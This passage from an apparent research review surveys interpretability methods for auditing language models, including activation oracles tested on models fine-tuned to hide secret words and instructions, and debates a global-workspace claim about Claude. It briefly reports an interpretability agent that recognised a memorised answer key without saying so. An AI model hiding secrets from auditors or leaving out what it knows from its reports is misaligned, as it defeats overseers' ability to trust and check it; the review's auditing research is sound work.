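Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported a more promising result in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a verbaliser trained on a wide mixture of tasks. The team trained theirs on about a million examples, which covered answering questions about system prompts, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after an activation. They then tested it on models with secrets, including 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it.

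The oracle found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The prompt didn't contain the word, so the oracle couldn't have found it by reconstructing the prompt. On another test, it found hidden instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. This is weaker evidence because the prompt contained the instructions in encoded form.

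The oracle may have succeeded where LIT scored zero because the secrets it had to report were ordinary words such as "gold" and "moon". To report "moon", the oracle only has to recognise a concept it already has, whereas a verbaliser would have to spell out an invented fantasy name. If so, the two findings are compatible, and oracles should be better at finding familiar concepts in unexpected places than at reporting facts that are new to them.

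*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and invented details when pressed. Many of their apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle works out the nearby text and paraphrases it. Predicting nearby text is a large part of the oracles' training, which encourages text inversion and so gives them an easy way to score well on the tests.

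*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) showed that some of the negative results were misleading too. When asked whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, the original oracle was right only half the time, the same as guessing. It tended to answer "No", but in about 83 per cent of pairs it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic example than for the non-sycophantic one. The scoring method had hidden this information.

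Bauer and colleagues also designed training questions that are hard to answer through text inversion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The text of the first part shouldn't reveal the answers, but its activations might. Training on these questions raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a new benchmark where zero is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

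A language model may be wrong when it judges that a question can't be answered from the text, so a text-only baseline is still necessary. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, better than the baseline of Qwen3-8B with the full text. With only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26. The 50-token result is better evidence that an oracle can add something to the text, though a score of 2.10 leaves a lot unexplained.

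Asking the oracle the same question several times also helps. On the secret-word task, its answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised this to 94.3 per cent but discarded four fifths of the cases. Agreement protects against random errors, but it doesn't solve the problem with the invented people, because a verbaliser that answers from its own training can give the same wrong answer ten times.

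A word may be missing from an oracle's answer, as from a J-lens readout, because of the tool and not the model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles given extra training on activations from models with secret words. This training could leave them with blind spots for the concept they had trained on, although one would expect it to make them better at reading those words.

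### When a false description is good enough

Oracles learn from questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which trains mostly without such questions. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description. After some initial training on summaries, the two train together, and the verbaliser's reward depends on how close the reconstruction is to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative over training.

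The reward favours descriptions that identify an activation, and a false description can do that. If the verbaliser writes "Spanish" whenever the text is Italian and "Italian" whenever it is Spanish, the reconstructor can learn the same code and reconstruct each activation correctly from a wrong description. The initial training makes a complete reversal unlikely, but smaller errors like this can remain. New texts wouldn't expose them, because the verbaliser and the reconstructor share the code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this objection more generally and compare it with the problem of trusting a model's written reasoning.

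*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the difference between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. In 40 conversations, a monitor model compared the true account of an activation with eight accounts of other activations. The true account won all 320 comparisons. When the other accounts were replaced with fluent versions of the true one that contained one, two or four false claims, the true account won only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

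Some drop was likely, because one false claim is a smaller difference than a whole different conversation. But an auditor usually knows which conversation an activation came from and wants to know whether a particular claim is true, such as that the model noticed it was being tested. The 320 wins are of little use for checking a claim like that.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness and accuracy separately. To measure usefulness, they had another language model answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, using only the NLA's description. To measure accuracy, they had a judge check each claim in the description against the source.

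Using descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the reader answered 79 to 86 per cent of the questions correctly, yet the source contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the descriptions' claims. For example, one text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. An NLA's description of it instead contains the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is about someone's real name. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" also keep part of the spelling of "Grizzell".

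The team also checked whether the descriptions conveyed more than the general subject. They compared each one with the description of a similar text that called for a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words but differ in who lent the book. As the team trained its own NLAs, the right description's advantage rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats, so by the end it made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable as the wrong description did. The descriptions therefore carried specific information, and more of it as training went on.

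During the same training, false claims and bad writing became more common. An index combining them correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96. Two things that rise over time will correlate even if neither causes the other, so these figures don't prove that better reconstruction requires more confabulation. The team's alternative, which rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations, kept much of the gain in usefulness with less growth in confabulation.

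The accuracy measure has a limitation that matters more for auditing. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if it isn't in the source text, but auditors look inside a model to find information that isn't there. If a model's activations encode that a scenario might be a test, and the NLA reports this when the text doesn't mention it, the judge would count the report as confabulation. The text-only baseline for verbalisers has the opposite effect because it gives a tool no credit for information that is in the text. Neither method can identify a true report of information missing from the text without independent evidence that the model encoded it.

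*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses tests based on auditing tasks, such as whether a hint misled the model or whether the model silently made something up. All the measures improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing results worse. Anyone who judged the tool by its training objective would have missed the decline.

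### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders learn to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. This objective doesn't require the features to be understandable to people, so it was encouraging when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that they often were.

A feature's interpretability is usually scored automatically. A language model reads text on which the feature is active and writes a description of it, and a model then uses that description to predict where else the feature is active. The feature counts as interpretable if the prediction is good. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* also repeated its scoring on randomly chosen pieces of text, in case the features made sense only where they were most active. This guards against choosing flattering examples, but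 it doesn't rule out that any network fed with language would produce features that are easy to describe.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this possibility on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights. For some copies, they drew weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

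| Network | Learned weights? | Same vector each time a token occurs? | Interpretability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes | High |
| Random weights | No | Yes | Often close to the normal network, especially in larger models |
| Noise as input | Yes | No | Near chance |

The scores thus depended more on consistent input than on training. This makes sense if many features each respond to a single token. A network with random weights still produces much the same activations whenever "dog" appears, so a language model can easily describe a feature that is active on "dog", even though the network has not learned anything about dogs.

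This means a high average score can't be treated as evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. An average can hide differences in the kinds of features each network has. Suppose a random network has 100 single-token features that each score 0.9, and a trained one has 80 of these and 20 abstract features that each score 0.8. The random network's average is slightly higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.88, although only the trained network has abstract features.

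The team found signs of such a difference by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random models they remained tied to one or a few. Earlier studies had also found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and chess-playing models. The control therefore discredits one score in one setting, not sparse autoencoders as a whole.

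An untrained network would be a useful check on the J-lens too, but it could give false reassurance. Random weights probably amplify directions more evenly than trained ones, so the lens's bias toward amplified directions would have less effect. If J-lens vectors had ten times the normal MLP gain in Sonnet 4.5 but hardly any extra gain in a randomly initialized copy, the difference might come from the vectors' connection to words, or just from training, which makes some directions more important than others.

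### Too many explanations that work

Some researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out a particular task, and explain what each component does. They usually accept a circuit if it reproduces the network's behaviour by itself. They can also start from a proposed algorithm and look for its intermediate steps in the activations. The match is perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same output.

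In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass these tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These are different algorithms, even though they give the same result, so it should be possible to say which one the network uses.

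The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The team found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Starting instead from two algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These toy networks only compute XOR, while a language model uses its neurons for many tasks. Training a network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so we don't know whether the problem is as bad there.

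Swapping "spider" for "ant" with the J-lens is the same general kind of test as these matches, so other descriptions of the same computation might pass it equally well. That possibility matters more to someone who claims to have found the model's workspace than to someone who wants to control the model.

### Published explanations as the answer key

If several explanations can pass the same tests, one might compare a new explanation with what human experts have already concluded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with an AI research agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of known circuits, ran experiments on them and explained what each did. GPT-5 then compared the explanations with those in six published analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a version that received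 a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments.

The answer key contained doubtful answers. For example, the published label for one attention head was "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that was careful enough not to use this description would have lost marks.

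Claude had also seen some of the answers. One of the six analyses concerns the circuit a model uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Claude listed this circuit's attention heads and their roles when asked about it without any data. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering them too. Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task, and its answers weren't perfect, so a reader of its reports might not have suspected that it remembered the circuit.

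To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Claude's accuracy held up until about 70 per cent of the mixture was noise and then fell substantially. The noise would have made little difference if Claude had only been reciting the published answer, so memory doesn't explain everything. But the stable accuracy before the drop could reflect either memory or the remaining signal in the results. Suppose the correct name has a probability of 0.8 in the original result. With 70 per cent noise it keeps 0.24, while a random word may receive 0.56. Because the random word changes from one prompt to the next, an agent that compares ten prompts could still spot the pattern without remembering anything.

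The team also tried an evaluation that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' published groupings of heads scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts' groupings therefore reflect something in the models, even if some of the labels are wrong.

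### Two earlier disputes

Researchers had argued about similar controls well before these tools existed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out that a probe predicting a word's part of speech from an activation might have memorised the words during training. Their control task gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The drop in accuracy from the real labels to the random ones, which they called selectivity, shows how much the probe relies on something other than memorisation. In the language model ELMo, probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second, so which layer seemed to represent grammar better depended on the measure.

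Tiago Pimentel and colleagues replied in 2020 that researchers measuring how much information an activation contains should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since an activation can contain information that the model never uses. Researchers now often use simple linear probes as the baseline for more elaborate tools. Bauer and colleagues, for instance, found that extra training on narrow tasks didn't make their oracles consistently better than linear probes.

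The second dispute is about interventions. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how changing an activation along one direction can alter the output even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose the first of two dimensions is 1 for spider and −1 for ant, but later layers read only the second, which is always 0. Copying either dimension from an ant prompt into a spider prompt has no effect on the output.

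Now copy the component along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The spider activation is (1, 0) and the ant activation is (−1, 0), so the new activation is

(1, 0) + [v · (−2, 0)] v = (0, −1)

The second dimension has changed from 0 to −1, which may change the output. The intervention has carried information from a dimension that the model doesn't use into a normally inactive pathway, making it look as though the diagonal stores the animal.

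Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended the method in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of the Wu group's arguments was that such an explanation still lets researchers predict and control what the model does. That is a good defence for a tool meant for steering, but it is less helpful if the claim is about how the model works when nobody intervenes.

J-lens swaps have some protection against this illusion. J-lens vectors have no component along a dimension that later layers never read, so the diagonal could not be a J-lens vector. But this protection holds only on average. If later layers read a dimension in most texts but not in the prompt under study, a swap in that prompt could still activate an unused pathway.

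### Keeping the tool and removing its object

Apart from the search for rival circuits, the most informative of these controls keep the tool but remove what it is supposed to detect. Whatever the tool still finds is the baseline that a real discovery has to exceed. Li and colleagues tested the verbaliser on a target model with the facts removed, Heap and colleagues applied the autoencoder to an untrained model, and Haklay and colleagues gave the agent scrambled evidence.

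It is hard to design a control that removes only what the tool is meant to detect. Replacing token embeddings with noise removes so much structure that almost any tool would pass, while random weights leave enough structure to produce features that look meaningful.

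## If verbal report is the criterion, can the workspace claim fail?

Global workspace theory predicts that people can report whatever is in their workspace, but psychologists mostly rely on people's reports to find out what they are aware of. If the same reports are used both to identify the workspace's contents and to confirm that those contents are reportable, that prediction cannot fail. Better controls on the J-lens would not answer this objection, because it applies to the theory behind the tool.

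In a typical experiment, a word flashes on a screen just before a pattern that makes it hard to see, and the participant says whether they saw it. Researchers sort the trials by that answer and compare the brain activity. Activity spreads further through the brain on the "seen" trials, which fits the workspace theory. But those are also the trials on which the participant had something to report, so some of the extra activity may come from reporting.

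Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain that the theory ties awareness closely to report because the workspace broadcasts its contents to many processes, including those that produce speech. They call this availability access consciousness, a purely functional notion. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished it in 1995 from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for whoever has it. Gurnee and colleagues make claims only about access and take no position on experience.

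### Hoel's objection

In July 2026, Erik Hoel argued in The Intrinsic Perspective that the J-lens makes the problem worse. The lens works backwards from a model's words to the activations that influence them, so it measures a disposition to report. Anyone who then uses the model's reports as evidence draws the prediction and the evidence from one source, which Hoel calls strict dependency. Hoel thinks the other workspace properties don't help, because they naturally go along with reportability, and asks how a reportable concept could fail to be involved in reasoning or generalisation.

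The argument goes back to Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*. It has five premises:

- Nobody can observe another system's experience directly, so researchers infer it from reports or other behaviour.
- A theory predicts the experience from data about the system's internal workings, such as a brain scan.
- The physical system determines both sets of data.
- A mismatch between the inferred and the predicted experience means that either the inference or the theory is wrong.
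- The theory makes at least two incompatible predictions.

Suppose a theory holds that someone sees red only when brain area R is active, and an engineer builds a machine that gives the same answers as a person but has nothing like area R. We would infer from its answers that it sees red, but the theory predicts that it doesn't. If the internal data can vary freely while the reports stay the same, such a substitute exists for every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel prove that, in that case, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

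A theory can avoid this by tying its predictions to the reports. Write o_r for the report data and o_i for the internal data. Strict dependency means that

o_i = f(o_r)

for some function f and for every conceivable set of data, including data that never occur. A theory that someone sees red whenever they can say so will never conflict with what they say. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory of this kind is either already falsified or unfalsifiable, and they suggest that global workspace theory is arguably one. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, gives the example of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that global accessibility doesn't cause consciousness but *is* consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold much the same view.

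Kleiner and Hoel use the term "lenient dependency" for cases between the two extremes, where the reports constrain the internal data without fully determining them. They knew of no existing theory or experiment that fitted this description.

### Can the lens and the reports disagree?

The J-lens does not seem to be strictly dependent on reports, because what the model says should not be enough to work out the readings. For example, the questions of how many legs a spider has and how many planets orbit the Sun both have the answer 8, but "spider" should rank high in the readings only for the first.

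Hoel could reply that the report data should include everything the model *would* say if asked. That makes the connection much closer, but still not strict, because the lens averages over a thousand unrelated texts and a model can depart from its average on any one prompt. Huginn, for instance, never reported the concepts injected into it. Conversely, Claude can answer questions about Tchaikovsky even though he has no J-lens vector.

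So mismatches can occur, and the claim's testability depends on how researchers treat them. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to choose between two options and began its answer with its less preferred option. The word "BUT" then ranked high in the J-lens, but the model argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases. When they began its answer with a factual error or with a choice that was wrong for someone else, it argued for the error only 3 per cent of the time. The team concludes that "BUT" reflects an objection that the model doesn't state.

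That may be right, but here the reading and the behaviour disagree, and the team trusts the reading. When the model has a concept that is missing from the lens, the team blames the lens. If researchers explain every mismatch in one of these two ways, no result can count against the claim about report.

Researchers can avoid this by interrupting the model after the disliked option and asking whether it has any reservations. They would need to ask the same question after the preferred option, since the question itself might prompt reservations. If the model expressed no more reservations about the disliked option than about the preferred one, "BUT" would not reflect an objection that the model can report.

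### Access is easier to observe than experience

Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma depends on the premise that nobody can observe experience directly. They contrast experience with temperature, where physicists can measure the motion of molecules with one instrument and the temperature with another. Claims about access are more like claims about temperature, because researchers can test both reasoning and report without treating either as a proxy for something hidden. They can find out whether a model reasons with a concept by changing the concept and checking the answer, and whether it can report the concept by asking.

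This also weakens the argument from substitutes. Hoel (2025) extends that argument to functional theories by noting that every program has a shortest equivalent, which gives the same outputs by different steps. A theory that treats the two programs differently conflicts with their identical outputs, and a theory that treats them alike depends only on the outputs. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) disputes the original argument and claims to prove that such substitutes don't exist for a broad class of functionalist theories.

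For access, the substitutes do little to weaken the workspace claim, even if they exist. Bubble sort and merge sort both put a list in order, but a programmer can tell which one a computer is running by looking at the intermediate steps. The existence of bubble sort doesn't refute the claim that a particular computer uses merge sort. Similarly, the existence of open models without clear blocks of layers doesn't show that Claude lacks a workspace.

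Hoel's objection to the claim about access therefore rests on the other half of the argument, that the remaining properties come with reportability anyway.

### Reporting a concept without reasoning with it

A model could report a concept without reasoning with it. Suppose a network links "the animal that spins webs" to "spider" and, by a separate route, to 8, the number of legs. It could give both answers, but swapping "spider" for "ant" would change only the name. When Gurnee and colleagues made swaps like this in Claude, the number usually changed too.

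Claude's last layers are a real example. Their contents are as reportable as anything in the model because they are about to become output, but almost no layers remain to reason with them. The team excludes these layers from the workspace, but Hoel thinks this after-the-fact exclusion is all that separates the team's theory from a trivial one.

Researchers could justify the exclusion with a better definition, one that counts a layer as part of the workspace only if later layers use its contents for something other than saying them. They would then swap unspoken steps one layer at a time and record where the final answer stops changing. The boundary might depend on the task, since in Claude's arithmetic changing the 21 stopped affecting the answer well before the proposed end of the workspace.

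For the same reason, Dehaene and Naccache accept that the team built the J-space to capture reportability but count the space's role in reasoning as a discovery. They also cite cases in which what models or people report doesn't match what they do. A language model's account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the result. Some visual illusions change what people say they see without changing how they reach for it.

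The table applies the same question to each property.

| Property | Could a model lack it for a concept it can report? | Result in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reasoning | Yes, if the report and the answer used separate routes | Swapping an unspoken step usually changed the answer |
| Directed modulation | Yes, as people can report a tune stuck in their head but not stop it | Instructions brought concepts in but often failed to keep them out |
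| Flexible generalisation | Yes, if few tasks besides report could use the concept | Most country swaps worked and no number swaps did |
| Selectivity | Yes, if routine tasks also depended on reportable concepts | Swapping the language didn't affect the continuation of a passage |
| Broad connections to later components | Yes, but the way the lens is built makes this unlikely | J-lens vectors had a high MLP gain |

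Hoel's objection is strongest for the last row, where the lens favours the result. It applies less strongly to generalisation. A concept that a model can report in answer to many questions must be available in many contexts, and averaging over texts selects for directions that work in many contexts. But that selection doesn't explain why the same country swap gave a fitting answer to each question.

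Dehaene and Naccache also look for self-monitoring, a system's ability to track its own states and errors. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about one of 40 concepts while it copied a sentence. The concept reached the lens's top five on nearly every trial, both in the finished model and in the base model, an earlier version not yet trained to act as an assistant. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93 per cent of trials in the finished model and 17 per cent in the base model. For "damn", the figures were 82 and 30 per cent.

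If self-monitoring came with reportable concepts, the two models should have been more alike. However, the lens supplied both measurements, and an assistant may just be more inclined to talk about failing. The team adds that the words may be a reaction to the instruction rather than the failure.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Even if each reportable concept had every property in the table, the concepts might not belong to a single system. In the external commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

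- Privileged set: some representations are available for report, flexible reasoning and similar uses.
- Privileged stream: these representations form a unified whole, for instance because they share the mechanisms that admit them and pass them on.
- Workspace in the theory's sense: the stream also connects specialised modules, has a limited capacity and broadcasts its contents to every module.

They find strong support for a privileged set. They see signs of a stream, but are not completely convinced that there is one. They also point out that the paper doesn't establish that there are modules, or broadcasting to all of them, as the traditional theory describes. They still don't object to the name "global workspace", because some of those details may be specific to humans. They remain highly uncertain about experience.

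A model's representations can be reportable without forming a stream. In their example, some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two kinds might have little influence on each other. The model could still report both through separate routes.

As evidence of unity, they consider the J-space's limited capacity, how earlier steps of a calculation shape later ones, and the attention heads that carry J-lens vectors. They find the evidence from the heads inconclusive because the published scores are averages, so a head might carry only some of the vectors or copy them imperfectly. One could rank the heads separately for number words and for words about emotions. If different heads ranked highest, that would favour a set over a stream.

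### Tests that reportability doesn't decide

Dehaene and Naccache propose several experiments based on research with people. One, the test mentioned above with images of varying contrast, looks for a threshold in the J-space. Reportability doesn't require a threshold, since a model could gradually become more likely to name the image as the contrast rises. Researchers should measure the concept's J-lens coordinate rather than its rank, because a word can jump into the top 25 even if its coordinate rises smoothly.

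A second test repeatedly presents a stimulus exactly at the threshold. In the brain, such a stimulus sometimes sets off a large response and sometimes hardly any. Suppose the average response is half the maximum. If entry is gradual, most trials will be near that average. If it is all-or-none, about half will be near the maximum and the rest near zero. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers need to look at the whole distribution.

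This test is harder to run on a language model because the same input produces essentially the same activations every time, so researchers would have to add a little random noise to the input. The experiment with blended countries varied the surrounding sentences instead and found two clusters, but it didn't use faint stimuli.

The third test is dual-task interference. When people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response can be hundreds of milliseconds late. Reportability does not imply that two concepts should interfere with each other like this. A good version of the test would pair a reasoning task with another reasoning task or a routine one, such as continuing a text, and score the model's answers. Workspace theory predicts much more interference from the first pairing. Dehaene and Naccache report that Claude's performance at arithmetic fell moderately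 when it also had to hold a concept in mind, but they consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of people. The figures given earlier for that experiment count answers in the J-lens, so scoring what the model writes would be a useful check.

They also suggest a test based on conditioning. People can learn that one event predicts another without being aware of the link if the events overlap, but according to the theory they need awareness if a second or two separates the events. Jack Lindsey devised a version for Claude in which the first word of a list determines the last. For example, a list that begins with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

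The formula for the lens doesn't predict this. But longer gaps may be harder for any model that has lost part of its activations. An equally large ablation outside the J-space would show whether the effect is specific to the J-space.

### Removing the report

Psychologists have tried to separate awareness from reporting with no-report paradigms. In binocular rivalry, researchers show each eye a different image, and the person's perception alternates between them. If the images move in opposite directions, the eyes tend to follow the one the person currently perceives. Once researchers have checked the eye movements against reports, they can track perception without asking.

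Using this method in 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues found that activity in frontal areas of the brain accompanied each switch when participants reported it, but was absent when they only watched. Frontal areas are central to the brain version of workspace theory, so some of the evidence for the theory may have reflected the task of reporting. But not all of the evidence depends on report, since Dehaene and Naccache cite 2021 work by Claire Sergent and colleagues that found the split between large and small responses at threshold even without one.

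No-report paradigms use eye movements in place of reports, but researchers trust the eye movements only after matching them to what people said. Kleiner and Hoel therefore treat these paradigms as one more way of inferring experience.

For a language model, the closest equivalent is a response that never names the concept. One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes close. The model was given a series of choices ending in A, was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to answer with a single letter. Words such as "repeat" appeared in the J-lens in the happy case, and words such as "switch" in the sad case. Swapping the directions for the two sets of words reversed the model's choice in both cases, although it never wrote any of those words.

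The "switch" vector might simply contain some of the vector for "B". One could rule this out with a series ending in B, where switching means answering A. If the same swap produced A, the model would have to be using the idea of switching.

### When the method predicts the theory

Workspace theory can clearly fail in the brain, where it makes predictions about particular places and times. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) tested whether the prefrontal cortex carries information about what people see. The results did not confirm the workspace theory's prediction, and the paper describes this as a challenge to the theory. The workspace claim about language models has fewer ways to fail, because the models have no prefrontal cortex and the team chose the boundaries of the workspace layers after looking at the data.

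Research on people also shows how strongly the choice of method can affect the conclusion. Itay Yaron and colleagues built the ConTraSt database from 412 experiments whose researchers had interpreted the findings using at least one of four leading theories. In 2022 they reported that they could use a study's methods alone to predict which theory it supported. In most of the studies, the researchers had also interpreted their findings afterwards instead of testing a prediction made in advance.

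This makes support for a theory less impressive when it comes from the method its proponents prefer. It doesn't show that any particular study was wrong, since researchers naturally choose methods that suit the theory they want to test. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024), in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, observes that for about two decades the proponents of almost every theory have concentrated on collecting support for their own. *Comparing theories of consciousness* (2021) describes two reviews that examined similar evidence about where consciousness arises in the brain and reached opposite conclusions.

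Gurnee and colleagues designed their experiments around global workspace theory and began with verbal report, the property that the theory's supporters use to identify conscious access. A team that began with another property, such as how strongly a representation responds to instructions, might have selected different directions. Nobody has checked whether those directions would also be the ones that Claude can put into words.

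## What would an independent validation look like?

Researchers could reverse the selection by starting with the representations that many later components use and testing whether the model can put them into words. If the J-space is a global workspace, most of these representations should be verbalisable, because in global workspace theory the workspace's contents are available to the processes that produce speech.

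Selecting on only one side can hide how far this is from true. The table uses invented counts for 10,000 representations in an imaginary model.

| Invented counts | Verbalisable | Not verbalisable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by many later components | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Used by few later components | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

A team that selects verbalisable representations might find that 80 per cent of them are widely used, compared with 5 per cent of the others, and conclude that it has found the workspace. A second team that selects widely used representations from the same model would find that only 40 per cent of them are verbalisable. The first team could miss this because 5 per cent looks negligible, but the group is so large that 5 per cent of it is 480 representations, more than the 320 that have both properties.

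Something like this could be true of Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that only a small fraction of SAE features align with the J-space, and that low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping dominate the rest. That leaves room for many exceptions. The MLP gain it reports for each group is also a median over 2,000 features, which would hardly move if 100 features in the bottom group had ten times the normal gain. The full distribution would reveal them.

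Reverse selection needs a list of representations that doesn't come from the lens. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda names SAEs and probes as other ways to reach the model's working memory, but says SAE features would need extra filtering because SAEs are optimized for sparsity, not importance. The features could be filtered by how many later components use them. To measure this, one would remove each feature from the model's activations on ordinary texts, count the attention heads and neurons whose activity changes, and check that the count holds on other texts.

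The next step is to inject the most widely used features and ask the model what it detects. Scorers would compare its answers with descriptions written beforehand from texts in which each feature is active. The model could answer in phrases, so it could still identify concepts that have no one-word name. For comparison, researchers should inject features that change the output just as much but act through few components, since any feature with a large effect on the output may be easier to notice.

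If the model could report most of the widely used features, this would be strong evidence for the workspace claim. If it could report only a minority, the J-space would be the verbal part of a larger shared store, and that store would lack the reportability that a workspace has in the theory. A low report rate could also result from a faulty injection method, so the test should include some concepts that the model is known to report.

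### Several properties, each measured in several ways

Reverse selection still measures each property with a single method. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described the multitrait–multimethod matrix, a design that shows how much of the agreement between measurements comes from using the same method. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods that are as different as possible, and compare all the correlations.

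Suppose people rate their own friendliness and diligence, and their colleagues rate them too. If the two self-ratings correlate at 0.6, but self-rated friendliness correlates with colleagues' ratings of friendliness at only 0.2, the self-ratings probably measure something like a tendency to rate oneself favorably. Someone who had only the self-ratings might conclude that friendly people are diligent.

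For the workspace claim, one could take several hundred concepts and score each on three properties, with and without the lens.

| Property | Measured with the J-lens | Measured without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalisability | How high the concept's word ranks in the readout | How often the model names the concept when asked |
| Use in reasoning | Effect of a J-lens swap on an answer that doesn't name the concept | Effect of the same exchange using averaged activations |
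| Broadcast | MLP gain of the concept's J-lens vector | Number of later components that respond when the text implies the concept |

Campbell and Fiske wanted to show, among other things, that traits were distinct. The workspace claim is instead that three properties go together, so the most important correlations here are between different properties measured by different methods.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the variance of each score has four sources: something common to all three properties (share s), something specific to the property (p), something specific to the lens (m), and noise. If the methods without the lens have nothing in common with it or with each other, the expected correlations are:

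- Same property, different methods: s + p
- Different properties, both measured with the lens: s + m
- Different properties, different methods: s

The table gives two invented cases. In the first, the lens creates most of the agreement (s = 0.1, p = 0.1, m = 0.5). In the second, the properties really do occur together (s = 0.5, p = 0.2, m = 0.1).

| Correlation between | Lens creates the agreement | Properties go together |
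|---|---|---|
| Different properties, both with the lens | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Same property, with and without the lens | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Different properties, with and without the lens | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A study that used only the lens would find 0.6 in both cases. The difference between the first and last rows is m, the lens's own contribution.

The design works only if the methods are really different. The template lens would be a poor second method because it estimates nearly the same quantity as the J-lens. The design also cannot rule out a common cause that affects every method. A model has probably learned more about France than about Bhutan, so it may name France more readily and reason with it more reliably, whether or not it has a workspace. Researchers should therefore compare concepts that occur about equally often in text.

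### A protocol

The table combines these designs with other precautions. Each step addresses a specific rival explanation, and researchers would fill in the last column before running the experiments.

| Step | Rival explanation | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
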